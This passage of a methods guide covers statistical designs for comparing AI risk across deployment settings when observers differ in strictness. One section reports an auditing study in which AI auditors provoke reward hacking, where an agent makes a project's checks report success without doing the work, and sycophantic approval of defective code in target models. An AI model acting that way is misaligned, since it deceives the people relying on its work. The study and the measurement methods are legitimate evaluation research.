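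3. Measure how much the observers' overall averages vary. With seven settings, this comes to about 0.69, of which 0.36 ÷ 7, or 0.05, is leftover interaction and noise. The remaining 0.64 is severity.
4. Do the same with the settings' averages to get the setting variance.

The first step needs at least two sessions in a cell, because noise and interaction can't be separated with only one. The estimate of a small variance can come out negative, and *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on bias in AI judges, follows the usual convention of setting such estimates to zero. With few observers, the estimate of the variance in severity is very rough. If severity is normally distributed and other errors are negligible, three observers give a 95 per cent interval from about a quarter of the estimated variance to about forty times it.

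*CyclicJudge* also reports the variance between judges for five AI models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The variance ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, and the models' average scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.8. The 0.64 in the running example therefore seems realistic, but the comparison is loose. *CyclicJudge* estimates the variance separately for each model, so each estimate combines severity with any interaction between judge and model.

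The D study commonly reports a generalizability coefficient, which for settings is the setting variance divided by the sum of the setting variance and the error variance of a setting's score relative to the others. One observer with 20 sessions per cell gives a coefficient of 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64. Adding sessions with the same observer cannot raise it above 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80. Three observers with 20 sessions per cell give 0.84.

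Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling for AI judges with 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 AI systems on items from several benchmarks, three times each. The study compared AI systems rather than deployment settings, but the algebra is the same, and the interaction between system and judge shrinks only with more judges. On MT-Bench, a single judge with unlimited items had a coefficient of at most 0.600. That panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8, and reaching the threshold took five judges.

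A better scoring procedure can also reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number needed on the same prompts fell from 18 to 3. Interaction almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, although the system shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often. Pairwise choice would be hard to use across deployment settings, since coding and clinical sessions don't contain answers to the same request. But any company can use clearer instructions and worked examples, which may be cheaper than adding observers.

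Generalizability theory measures how much observers vary but does not identify which ones are strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit in which AI judges repeatedly scored the same essays, therefore combines it with a model that estimates each rater's severity.

### Two AI auditors and two target models

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, paired each AI auditor with each target model. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and the surroundings, and tries to provoke a given behaviour in a target model. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so Grok audited itself in one of the four pairs. Three other AI models scored the transcripts from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more of the behaviour.

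The study crossed auditors with target models, not with deployment settings. Every audit concerned a coding agent, so the results can't show whether an auditor who is severe about code would also be severe in a clinic.

The researchers looked for three behaviours. Harmful compliance meant that the agent built something harmful as part of an ordinary task. Reward hacking meant that it made a project's checks report success without doing the work. Sycophancy meant that it approved a defective code change under pressure from the user. Each auditor worked with no extra material, with a real codebase for inspiration, or with transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark. The plan called for 20 runs in each cell. These are the average scores without extra material:

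| Behaviour | Auditor | DeepSeek as target | Grok as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| Harmful compliance | GPT-5.6 Sol | refused | refused |
| Harmful compliance | Grok 4.5 | 7.73 | 6.47 |

The reward-hacking rows show what would have gone wrong without crossing. If GPT-5.6 had audited only Grok, and Grok had audited only DeepSeek, DeepSeek would have looked much worse than Grok (3.85 against 1.70). With the auditors swapped, Grok would have looked much worse (4.78 against 1.68). When the same auditor tests both targets, their scores differ by 0.02 with GPT-5.6 and 0.93 with Grok. The 0.02 difference is hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 provoked so little reward hacking that both scores are close to the bottom of the scale.

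Both auditors found DeepSeek more sycophantic than Grok, by 2.35 points when GPT-5.6 was the auditor and 5.05 when Grok was. Grok drew higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5.6 did from DeepSeek but lower ones from itself, so one number per auditor cannot describe the difference between them. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that noise between runs is unlikely to explain this, though Slater and colleagues did not test the interaction between auditor and target. The same judges scored every run, so the differences come from the behavior the auditors provoked rather than from how strictly the auditors graded.

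What the researchers did test was whether the effect of the extra material depended on the auditor–target pair. It did for all three behaviours, most clearly for reward hacking (p < 0.0001) and least clearly for harmful compliance (p = 0.038). They treat the results for individual pairs as descriptive:

- **Reward hacking.** The transcripts raised scores in all four pairs. The codebase lowered them when Grok was the auditor, from 4.78 to 1.32 with Grok as the target and from 3.85 to 1.78 with DeepSeek. It made little difference to GPT-5.6, whose scores were already near the minimum.
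- **Sycophancy.** With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.70 to 4.10 and raised Grok's from 3.35 to 5.00. With Grok as the auditor, neither resource had a clear effect.
- **Harmful compliance.** With Grok as the auditor, the transcripts raised DeepSeek's score from 7.73 to 8.85 but did not raise Grok's. The codebase lowered Grok's score from 6.47 to 3.83 and left DeepSeek's about the same.

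In follow-up experiments on the reward-hacking result, the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase that the transcripts had produced, and the transcripts produced no such increase with a different description of the behaviour. An auditor's apparent severity can therefore depend on its briefing, so a company that crosses AI auditors with settings should keep the briefing as similar as the settings allow.

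The refusals came from a safeguard that, in the harmful-compliance audits, flagged calls to GPT-5.6 as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them unless the auditor had the codebase. This left four cells empty, two conditions for each of two targets. Slater and colleagues then left GPT-5.6 out of the analysis of harmful compliance, so that part of the study had only one auditor and was no longer crossed. A company could have the same problem in its riskiest settings, where an AI auditor is probably most likely to refuse. It should run a few sessions in every cell before committing to the full design, and decide in advance how to analyse the results if some cells stay empty.

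### What full crossing costs

Full crossing is usually cheap for AI judges that read stored transcripts, because the company only has to send the same files to another model and pay for the computing. However, a repeated request may return a saved answer instead of a new judgment. In Anand's study, 99.8 per cent of the repeat judgments were at first exact copies from a cache, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Judges from the same model family also tend to agree with each other more than with judges from other families, so a panel may be less varied than its size suggests.

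Human experts cost far more. If a session takes half an hour to score, each observer needs 70 hours to score 20 sessions in each of seven settings, so seven observers need 490 hours. Assigning one observer to each setting would take 70 hours in total. The company can reduce the hours by scoring fewer sessions in each cell, but every observer still needs access to every setting. That requires 49 permissions instead of seven, including some for patient records, bank accounts or legal advice.

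Some observers may also lack the expertise for some settings. The company can then cross observers only among the settings for which they qualify.

### Radiologists who read different patients

Medical researchers have found ways to reduce this labour. To compare two kinds of scan, such as digital and film mammograms, they have several radiologists read many patients' images. The radiologists correspond to observers, the kinds of scan to settings, and the patients to sessions. In a fully crossed study, every radiologist reads every patient's images from both kinds of scan. *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) describes the large number of readings per radiologist as a drawback of this design.

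The alternative is a split-plot design, in which the organisers divide the radiologists and the patients into groups, and each group of radiologists reads only its own group of patients. Every radiologist still reads both kinds of scan, so her severity cancels out of the comparison.

*Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) shows mathematically that this can give more precision for the same number of radiologists and readings. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) explains that readings of the same patient are correlated, so each additional one adds less information. However, the researchers have to verify the true diagnosis of more patients.

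In the running example of AI sessions, suppose the session variance of 4 is made up of 3 from the session itself, such as an awkward user, and 1 from lapses in the observer's reading. Three observers each score 20 sessions per setting. If each scores a different 20, the variance of the difference between two settings is 0.24, as before. If all three score the same 20, it is 0.44, because an awkward user now affects all three scores. Doubling the observers to six, still with the same 20 sessions, reduces the variance only to 0.37. With separate sessions, three observers could reach 0.37 by scoring 10 each per setting, half as many as before.

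The mammography study VIPER provides some evidence from practice. Gallas compares its split-plot design, which divided 20 radiologists into four groups, to a fully crossed one. The cleanest comparison is for specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly clear. Gallas lists 308 such women for both designs. The standard error was 0.040 when each radiologist read mammograms from 154 of them and 0.039 when each read mammograms from all 308, so half the readings gave almost the same precision.

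The figures for overall accuracy look even better for the split-plot design, with a standard error of 0.023 from 3,480 readings against 0.041 from 8,700. But this design also had 80 cancer cases instead of 30, which probably explains much of the gain. (The 8,700 is also more than 20 radiologists could produce by reading each of the listed 338 cases once.)

The decision to split therefore depends on whether observers' time or sessions are scarcer. Mall, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2015), in *Implementation and value of using a split-plot reader design*, found that a study needs fewer readers if it has more cases, and fewer cases if it has more readers. Ordinary AI deployments produce plenty of sessions, and monitors can score them without first needing a test such as a biopsy. Separate sessions will therefore often be better for human monitors, while AI judges can read every session.

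Splitting goes too far, though, when no two readers share a case. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) gave each case to only one reader because readers were few and short of time. This spreads the work widely, but it can't show how two readers would judge the same case. Gallas's rule of thumb is at least three readers per case, so that researchers can estimate how much readers vary. In every setting, a company could give each monitor 15 sessions of her own and 5 that all the monitors score.

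These results support giving observers different sessions within each setting, but not giving them different settings. Gallas warns that when different radiologists read the two kinds of scan, a study has more variability and needs more readers, cases and readings. A company that can't send every observer to all seven settings will lose some within-observer comparisons, and how much precision it loses depends on which settings each observer skips.

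## Balanced incomplete rotation: every observer in some of the settings

Observers who each skip some settings can still support a fair comparison if the settings they do see overlap in the right way. The smallest useful example has three settings, A, B and C, and three observers, P, Q and R, who each see two. An average observer would score A at 3, B at 5 and C at 4. P has a severity of +2, Q of 0 and R of −2. Leaving out interaction and noise, they report:

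| Observer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (severity +2) | 5 | 7 | – |
| Q (severity 0) | – | 5 | 4 |
| R (severity −2) | 1 | – | 2 |
| **Average of the reports** | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **True level** | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The averages make A and C look equally risky, although C is a point worse. C looks too good because its observers were Q and the lenient R, and B looks too bad because its observers were Q and the strict P. A's average is right only because P's strictness happens to offset R's leniency.

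The differences within each observer's scores match the true gaps between settings. P puts B two points above A, Q puts C one point below B, and R puts A one point below C. R saw both A and C, so R's scores give that gap directly. P's and Q's scores give the same gap through B, since two points up and one point down leaves C one point above A.

### What the loop can check

The three differences form a loop from A to B to C and back to A:

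(B − A) + (C − B) + (A − C) = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0

Severity cancels out of each difference, so only interaction and noise can make the sum differ from zero. If R gave A a 4 instead of a 1, the last difference would be +2 and the sum would be 3.

How large a departure is worrying depends on s, the variance that interaction and noise add to one cell, which is 0.36 in the running example. The sum involves six cells, so its standard deviation is √(6 × 0.36), or 1.47 points. Interaction and noise together would produce a sum of 3 or more in either direction about 4 per cent of the time, and noise alone would do so only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A sum of 3 therefore suggests a substantial interaction, while a sum of 1 is little evidence of one.

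The loop doesn't show which score is odd. Least squares, the standard way to fit the scores, spreads the discrepancy evenly and takes one point off each difference. It then puts B one point above A instead of two, and A one point above C instead of one below. R's odd score for A has also distorted the comparison between B and C, neither of which received an odd score. In a larger design with many loops, an analyst can look for the cell shared by the loops that don't sum to zero. A loop can also sum to zero because two interactions offset each other, so a sum of zero is weaker evidence of no interaction than a large sum is of an interaction.

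### The conditions for balance

Statisticians call a rotation like this a balanced incomplete block design. The odd word "block" comes from farming, where Frank Yates first used these designs and a block might be a field in which only some of the crop varieties fitted. Here the observer is the block. The design is incomplete because no observer sees every setting, and balanced because every pair of settings has the same number of observers in common. Five numbers describe it:

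- v, the number of settings
- b, the number of observers
- k, the number of settings each observer sees
- r, the number of observers each setting gets
- λ (lambda), the number of observers who see both settings of any given pair

These numbers have to fit together. Counting the cells by observer gives b × k and counting them by setting gives v × r, so

bk = vr

For the second condition, pick one setting, say the clinic. Each of its r observers also sees k − 1 other settings, which makes r(k − 1) encounters with other settings. Balance requires these to cover each of the v − 1 other settings λ times, so

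λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)

In the three-setting loop, v = 3, b = 3, k = 2, r = 2 and λ = 1. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) adds a third condition, Fisher's inequality, which requires at least as many observers as settings. A company with five observers and seven settings therefore can't use a balanced incomplete design.

Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee that a design exists. For example, 22 settings and 22 observers who each see seven settings would meet them with λ = 2, but mathematicians have proved that no such design exists. For small numbers of settings, the easiest way to find a design is to look in a published list.

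For seven settings there are several choices. The variance in the last column is for the difference between any two settings, after correction for severity:

| Settings per observer (k) | Observers (b) | Observers per setting (r) | λ | Cells | Efficiency | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 42 | 0.58 | 0.571s |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.857s |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 28 | 0.875 | 0.571s |
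| 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 42 | 0.97 | 0.343s |

Efficiency, λv/(rk), is the share of precision that remains after correcting for observers' severity. If all observers were equally strict, the analyst could subtract one setting's average from another's, and the variance of the difference would be 2s/r. Because they differ, the analyst has to use part of the data to estimate how strict each one is, which raises the variance to 2ks/(λv). Efficiency is the first variance divided by the second. With three settings per observer it is 7/9, so the correction reduces precision by 22 per cent.

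The first and last rows of the table both have 42 cells, but the variance is much lower in the last. Twenty-one observers bring 21 unknown severities, and each of them scores only two settings from which to estimate one. So for a fixed number of cells, it pays to have each observer see more settings. (Five settings per observer would take 21 observers, which is probably too many for most companies.)

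Where a balanced design exists, no other design with the same b, k and v gives a lower average variance over all pairs of settings. Bailey and Cameron cite a proof of this and a later one that extends the result to other standard criteria, including the worst case. An unbalanced design with more observers may still be more informative.

### A rotation for seven settings

The design with seven observers and three settings each takes a minute to write down. Number the settings from 1 to 7. Give the first observer settings 1, 2 and 4, and add one to each number for the next observer, going back to 1 after 7:

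| Observer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The balance can be seen by placing the seven numbers around a circle, where any two are one, two or three steps apart by the shorter way. In the first row, 1 and 2 are one step apart, 2 and 4 are two, and 4 and 1 are three, so each distance occurs once. Adding one to every number turns the trio one step around the circle, so over the seven rows each pair occurs exactly once.

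Each column contains all the numbers from 1 to 7, so every setting comes first for one observer, second for another and third for someone else. If observers tend to grow stricter or more tired as they go, this order keeps that from putting particular settings at a disadvantage. Some other problems of order remain.

The numbers are only placeholders, and a chance procedure should decide what they stand for:

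1. Put the seven settings in random order and number them from 1 to 7 in that order.
2. Put the seven observers in random order and assign them to the rows in that order.

Renaming the settings does not change how often two of them share an observer, so the design stays balanced whatever the draw. Each observer has a three in seven chance of getting the clinic and a one in seven chance of getting it first. The draw still matters because the rotation cancels differences in observers' severity but not interactions between an observer and a setting, as with someone like the former nurse who asks for the clinic.

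With 20 half-hour sessions per cell, this rotation takes 210 hours of scoring, compared with 490 for full crossing. Each observer spends 30 hours and needs access to three settings.

In return, if the company corrects for severity, the difference between any two settings has a variance of 0.857 × 0.36 = 0.31, or a standard error of 0.56 points. If it just compared the average scores of the clinic and the coding tool, the severity of the one observer they share would cancel out, but the severities of the other two in each setting would not, and they would raise the variance to 0.52.

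Most of the information about a pair of settings comes from observers who did not see both. Alone, the one observer who saw both the clinic and the coding tool would give a variance of 2s for the difference. The other six together would give 1.5s. One of them may have compared the clinic with the bank, for example, and another the bank with the coding tool. Combining the direct and indirect evidence gives 0.857s. Indirect comparisons assume that an observer's severity carries over from one setting to the next, so they are more exposed to interaction. If the interactions are random, s already includes their effect, but it does not if, say, all the observers with a medical background are stricter in the clinic.

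### Chains, loops and hubs

A balanced design is often impossible because the company has too few observers or some of them lack clearance for some settings. The company then needs at least a connected design, in which observers who each worked in more than one setting link every pair of settings, directly or through other settings. If the design has two unconnected parts, no analysis can compare settings in one part with settings in the other.

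Suppose three observers have clearance for confidential records, and each scores the clinic, the bank and the legal help line. Four other observers each score customer support, the coding tool, the tutoring service and the recruitment office. This design fills 25 cells, more than the 21 of the balanced rotation, and compares settings well within each group. But no observer scores both the clinic and customer support, so the two settings' scores may differ only because the cleared observers are stricter.

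If one of the cleared observers also scores customer support, the design becomes connected, and the variance for the difference between the clinic and customer support is 1.56s. Having a second cleared observer score it too reduces the variance to 0.89s, a large gain for one more cell, and the comparison no longer depends on one person's habits in customer support.

Variances like these are easy to work out by hand if the design is treated as an electrical circuit. Bailey and Cameron show that if every observer and every setting is a junction, and every cell is a one-ohm wire joining its observer to its setting, then the variance of the difference between two settings is s times the resistance between them. Resistances add along a single route, and adding a second route lowers the total resistance.

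Six observers can link seven settings in a chain, where the first scores settings 1 and 2, the second scores 2 and 3, and so on to the sixth, who scores 6 and 7. The design is connected, but settings 1 and 7 can be compared only through all twelve cells, so the variance of their estimated difference is 12s. In the running example, the standard error is 2.08 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless because the settings themselves have a standard deviation of only 0.8.

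A seventh observer who scores settings 7 and 1 closes the chain into a loop. Two routes now connect the worst pair, one of six cells and one of eight. Their combined resistance is 6 × 8 ÷ (6 + 8), so the variance is 3.43s, less than a third of the worst variance in the open chain.

A company with only six observers could use a hub instead. Every observer scores customer support, which requires no special clearance, and one other setting. Any two settings are then at most four cells apart, so the largest variance is 4s. Bailey and Cameron show that, when each observer sees two settings and there are just enough observers to connect the design, a hub gives the lowest average variance of any arrangement.

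The next table adds two designs that come from deleting rows of the balanced rotation. The last column counts independent checks like the loop sum, which equals cells − settings − observers + 1:

| Design | Observers | Cells | Worst variance | Standard error, in points | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 12 | 12s | 2.08 | 0 |
| Hub | 6 | 12 | 4s | 1.20 | 0 |
| Loop | 7 | 14 | 3.43s | 1.11 | 1 |
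| Balanced, two rows missing | 5 | 15 | 2.38s | 0.92 | 4 |
| Balanced, one row missing | 6 | 18 | 1.5s | 0.73 | 6 |
| Balanced | 7 | 21 | 0.857s | 0.56 | 8 |

The chain and the hub produce an estimate for every pair of settings but have no checks, so if one observer behaves oddly in one setting, the cell averages won't show it.

The balanced rotation uses 50% more cells than the loop, but that explains only part of its advantage. If each observer in the loop scored 30 sessions in each of their two settings, matching the balanced rotation's 60 sessions per observer, the worst standard error would still be 1.00 points, compared with 0.56 for the balanced rotation.

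Five observers who follow any five rows of the balanced rotation also do better than seven in a loop, which gives a practical option to a company with too few observers to satisfy Fisher's inequality. The same result means that the full design stays connected if any two of its seven observers fall ill or resign. Losing one observer turns the loop into a chain, and losing a second disconnects it.

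### When clearances forbid some cells

If only a few cells are forbidden, the company may be able to keep the full balanced design. Suppose two of the seven observers are barred from the clinic. The company can repeat the random draw until neither of them is assigned there, which takes three or four draws on average. Every permitted allocation is still equally likely.

If only two observers have clearance for the clinic, balance is impossible, because every setting needs three. The company can then leave the third clinic cell empty. The variance of the difference between the clinic and another setting rises from 0.857s to 1.34s for the two settings that the barred observer does score, and to 1.07s for the other four. Comparisons that don't involve the clinic barely change, with variances of at most 0.91s.

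When more is missing, a reasonable aim is to give settings nearly equal numbers of observers and to have the number of observers shared by each pair of settings differ by at most one. But this near-balance doesn't guarantee a good design. Bailey and Cameron compare designs for eight settings and 12 observers, with two settings per observer and three observers per setting. The best designs were those that stayed connected after the loss of any two observers. One design had nearly equal sharing but could become disconnected after fewer losses, and it ranked only eighth on average variance.

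Giving every setting the same number of observers can increase the average variance when each setting gets very few. With as many observers as settings and two settings per observer, the loop has the lowest average variance for up to eight settings. From nine settings on, the best design is a small loop of three or four settings, with the other settings all attached to the same one of these. With 12 settings, this design has an average variance of 3.42s, against 4.33s for one big loop. Bailey and Cameron report that some statisticians were so used to equal numbers that they assumed the computer program that found such designs had an error.

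A company with a dozen settings should keep the chains of shared observers between them short, which it can do by using one easily accessible setting as a hub. Each setting attached to the hub then depends on a single observer. A company that worries more about one observer's interaction with a setting than about average variance might still prefer the loop, though asking each observer to see a third setting would be better.

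### How much overlap is enough?

Survey researchers face a related problem. Some interviewers get more refusals than others, and so do some areas, but the two effects are hard to separate because interviewers mostly work close to home. *Separating interviewer and area effects using a cross-classified multilevel logistic model* (Vassallo, Durrant and Smith, 2016) uses simulation to test how small the samples and how geographically restricted the assignments can be while still separating the two effects.

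They generated artificial surveys in which they knew the true size of both effects, and checked how well a statistical model recovered them. They varied how many areas each interviewer worked in, the number of interviewers, the total sample size, the response rate and the relative sizes of the effects. About three areas per interviewer were enough for good estimates, and spreading interviewers more widely brought at most very small gains. With the sample size and number of areas fixed, using more interviewers also improved the estimates.

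The simulation doesn't support a rule of three settings per AI auditor, even though observers in the seven-setting rotation also see three each. Its outcome was whether a household took part, a yes or no rather than a score from 0 to 10. Its purpose was to estimate how much interviewers and areas vary, and one can know that settings vary a good deal without knowing whether the clinic is worse than the bank. The model also has one term for the interviewer and one for the area but none for the interaction between them, so it leaves out people who are strict only in certain places.

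The number of settings per observer also can't guarantee a connected design. Six observers could each see three of six settings and still leave the design disconnected, if the first three all saw A, B and C and the other three all saw D, E and F. But the simulation suggests that modest overlap can help a lot, which agrees with the arithmetic for chains and loops.

Overlap can also be too small within a cell. Educational testing has this problem when examiners can't mark every essay, because the only way to compare their severity is through the essays that two or more of them marked. If there are few such essays, a few unusual ones can shift every examiner's estimated severity.

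In the running example, suppose the single cleared observer who connects the clinic's group with customer support scores only 5 sessions there instead of 20. The variance of that cell rises from 0.36 to 0.16 + 4/5 = 0.96, and the variance of the difference between the clinic and customer support roughly doubles, from 0.56 to 1.16. Extra sessions elsewhere could reduce it only slightly, because every comparison between the two groups depends on that cell. When time is short, it makes sense to cut sessions from cells that have many alternatives and keep them in cells that are needed to connect the groups.

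### Two AI evaluations from 2026

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows what partial overlap can look like in practice. An AI system and human audiologists held consultations with the same simulated patients, in 30 Chinese and 28 English cases. Two of four audiologists then scored each transcript without knowing whether it came from the AI, and every possible pair of raters had some transcripts in common. Some raters had also conducted consultations, which may not have been ideal, but they were never given their own to score. This restriction is much like an auditor lacking clearance for a particular setting.

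Three of the four raters worked in both languages, but the fourth, R3, worked only in Chinese. On a five-point scale, the AI outscored the humans by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. R3 reported the largest advantage for the AI, 2.34 points. Without R3, the advantage in Chinese falls to about 1.3, which roughly halves the difference between the languages. Li and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether R3 was unusually harsh or, as a native speaker, more sensitive to faults.

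R3 scored both the AI's and the human's transcript for the same cases, so constant severity would cancel out of the difference and is an unlikely explanation. R3 may instead have been especially hard on the human transcripts, which is an interaction, or may have received cases in which the humans did badly. The three bilingual raters connect the two languages, so an analyst could compare each one's Chinese and English scores. But the human audiologists also worked in their own languages, so even a perfect rotation of raters could not show whether the AI's advantage differed because of the language or because the AI was compared with different audiologists. Li and colleagues accept that their design can't separate these effects.

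In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026), no two raters judged the same pair of texts. A language model had written 130 short replies to each of three pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Five politics students compared the replies in pairs and chose which was more convincing, which was more emotional and which people would be more likely to share. Each claim had 8,385 possible pairs, and every student got a different 170 of them so that together they would cover as many as possible.

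This ruled out the usual measures of agreement, which need two people to judge the same thing. Kronfeld and colleagues instead used each student's choices to rank the replies, then compared the five rankings. Average agreement was 0.33 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was better than chance in eight of nine comparisons, but the result is hard to interpret. Each student saw a given reply only two or three times, so the rankings were rough, and low agreement could reflect different tastes or too little data.

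The missing overlap did less harm here than it would with one observer per setting. All five students worked on all three claims, and about 70 per cent of the replies appeared in at least one pair for every student. A student's general strictness also could not affect the choices, because the student had to pick one reply from each pair. Still, a little overlap would have reduced coverage only slightly. If 20 of each student's 170 pairs had been the same for all five, the study would have covered 770 different pairs per claim instead of 850, and the researchers could have measured directly how often the students agreed.

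## Random assignment, and how the three designs compare

Full crossing and rotation both need observers who can work in more than one setting. A company may have none, because learning a second setting takes too long or because each client wants one familiar person. It can still assign observers to settings at random, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Random assignment removes the self-selection that sends strict observers to risky settings, but differences in how strictly observers judge remain in the data.

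### What a draw guarantees

Three observers with severities of +1, 0 and −1 draw lots for the clinic, the bank and the tutoring service. There are six equally likely results. The last column shows how far the reported difference between the clinic and the tutoring service then lies from the true one, leaving out interaction and noise:

| Clinic | Bank | Tutoring service | Error in the difference |
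|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

Statisticians call this procedure unbiased because its errors average zero across the six possible draws. But the company carries out only one draw, and each of the six is wrong by at least a point.

With seven observers and seven settings, random assignment puts the strictest observer in the riskiest setting one time in seven. About one draw in eight produces a correlation of +0.5 or more between severity and risk, which is as strong as the self-selection in the earlier example. Such a draw exaggerates the differences between settings as much as self-selection would.

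The difference is that chance is equally likely to produce a correlation of −0.5, and that its effect shrinks as observers are added. If m randomly assigned observers each score an unlimited number of sessions in one setting, the difference between two settings has a variance of 2 × (0.64 + 0.16) ÷ m:

| Observers per setting | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.32 |

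In the running example, the true difference between two settings has a standard deviation of 1.13 points. So with one observer per setting, the typical error is larger than the typical difference the company wants to measure, however many sessions it pays for. Using four observers per setting halves the error, and using sixteen halves it again. But when strict observers choose the risky settings, a true gap of 1.6 points is measured as 2.4 on average, whether each setting has one observer or a hundred.

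Assigning two or more observers to each setting also lets the company estimate how much observers vary. With only one per setting, it could not divide the variance of 1.44 between settings and observers. If there are two, the variance between observers in the same setting estimates the combined variance from severity, interaction and noise, which is 1.00. The averages of the seven settings have a variance of 0.64 + 1.00/2 = 1.14, and subtracting the 0.50 leaves 0.64 for the settings. This works because random assignment makes observers in the same setting no more alike than any other two observers.

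Random assignment also benefits the observers. *The anchoring method* warns that survey managers who retrain interviewers with extreme results may be criticising good interviewers for the areas they work in, and that some may leave. Random assignment doesn't prevent this in any single case, since somebody still has to take the worst setting, but nobody is given it because they have a reputation for toughness.

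### How to carry out the draw

A company can reduce the luck in the draw by deciding beforehand which results it will allow:

1. List the observers who are eligible for each setting, and close the list before anyone knows the result.
2. Put observers with similar expertise or similar past severity into groups.
3. Draw within each group, so that every setting gets its share of each.
4. Publish the list, the groups, the program and the source of the seed before the draw. (A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same draw.)

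A company that picks its own random seed can try several in private and publish the one that gives the assignments it likes. It could instead commit to using a number that nobody knows yet, such as next Saturday's lottery result.

Suppose there are fourteen auditors, two for each setting, and past records divide them into a strict group of seven with an average severity of +0.6 and a lenient group of seven with an average of −0.6. A draw that ignores the groups would send two strict auditors to the clinic 23 per cent of the time. Drawing one auditor from each group for every setting prevents this. The grouping accounts for 0.36 of the 0.64 severity variance. With 20 sessions per cell under either method, it reduces the standard error of a difference between settings from about 1.0 to 0.8 points.

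Fienberg and Tanur (1987) explain in *Experimental and Sampling Structures* that randomization gives every treatment an equal chance of being helped or handicapped by an outside influence, while grouping (which they call blocking) separates that influence out. A company can group only by factors it has recorded. Randomization also balances factors the company didn't think of, but only on average.

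Grouping removes a difference in severity between clinicians and programmers only if both groups go to every setting in the comparison.

### The randomization test

Random assignment also lets us test whether settings differ without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. For example, six auditors might draw lots to send three to the clinic and three to the coding tool. If the clinic's auditors report averages of 6, 7 and 8 and the others report 3, 4 and 5, the settings differ by three points on average.

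The test assumes that each auditor would have reported the same average in either setting. The six averages are then fixed, and only the random draw decided which three ended up under "clinic". There are 20 ways to assign three of the six auditors to the clinic. The analyst calculates the difference between the settings for each of the 20 and counts how many are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Here two are, the actual assignment and its reverse, which puts the three strictest auditors in the coding tool. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

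No result from these six auditors can give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even with a gap of nine points or a thousand sessions per auditor. With eight auditors, four in each setting, there are 70 splits and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. So a company using this test at the conventional 5 per cent level with equal groups needs at least four observers in each setting.

The test has to repeat the draw that took place, so it must shuffle the six auditors, because the company drew lots for them and not for each session. Shuffling the 120 sessions would easily give a more impressive figure, but only because they can be split in so many more ways.

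Grouping the auditors before the draw also reduces the number of possible splits, which raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. If the eight auditors form two groups of four, and the draw sends two from each group to each setting, there are only 36 possible splits and the smallest p-value rises to 0.056. With four matched pairs, there are 16 splits and the smallest p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Close matching makes the estimate more precise but leaves fewer splits to compare it with. A company with few observers may prefer a statistical model, which doesn't have this minimum p-value but depends on assumptions about how severity is distributed.

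With one observer per setting, the company can't test whether seven settings differ at all, because each of the 5,040 possible assignments would produce the same seven numbers in a different order, with the same spread. At best, it can test whether the scores follow a ranking of the settings by risk that it wrote down in advance.

According to Fienberg and Tanur, people at first valued chance selection mainly for its fairness and objectivity. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Alexander Tchuprov also used it to make probability calculations on the resulting data valid.

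### Mahalanobis's five interviewers

In India, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis applied random assignment to the interviewers in a survey of factory workers' economic conditions. He divided an industrial area into five subareas and, as Fienberg and Tanur describe, had five independent random samples of workers drawn in each. Each of the five interviewers took one sample in every subarea, although assigning one interviewer to each subarea would have been cheaper. This gave five separate estimates for the whole area, one from each interviewer, and the differences among them showed how much the answers depended on who asked the questions.

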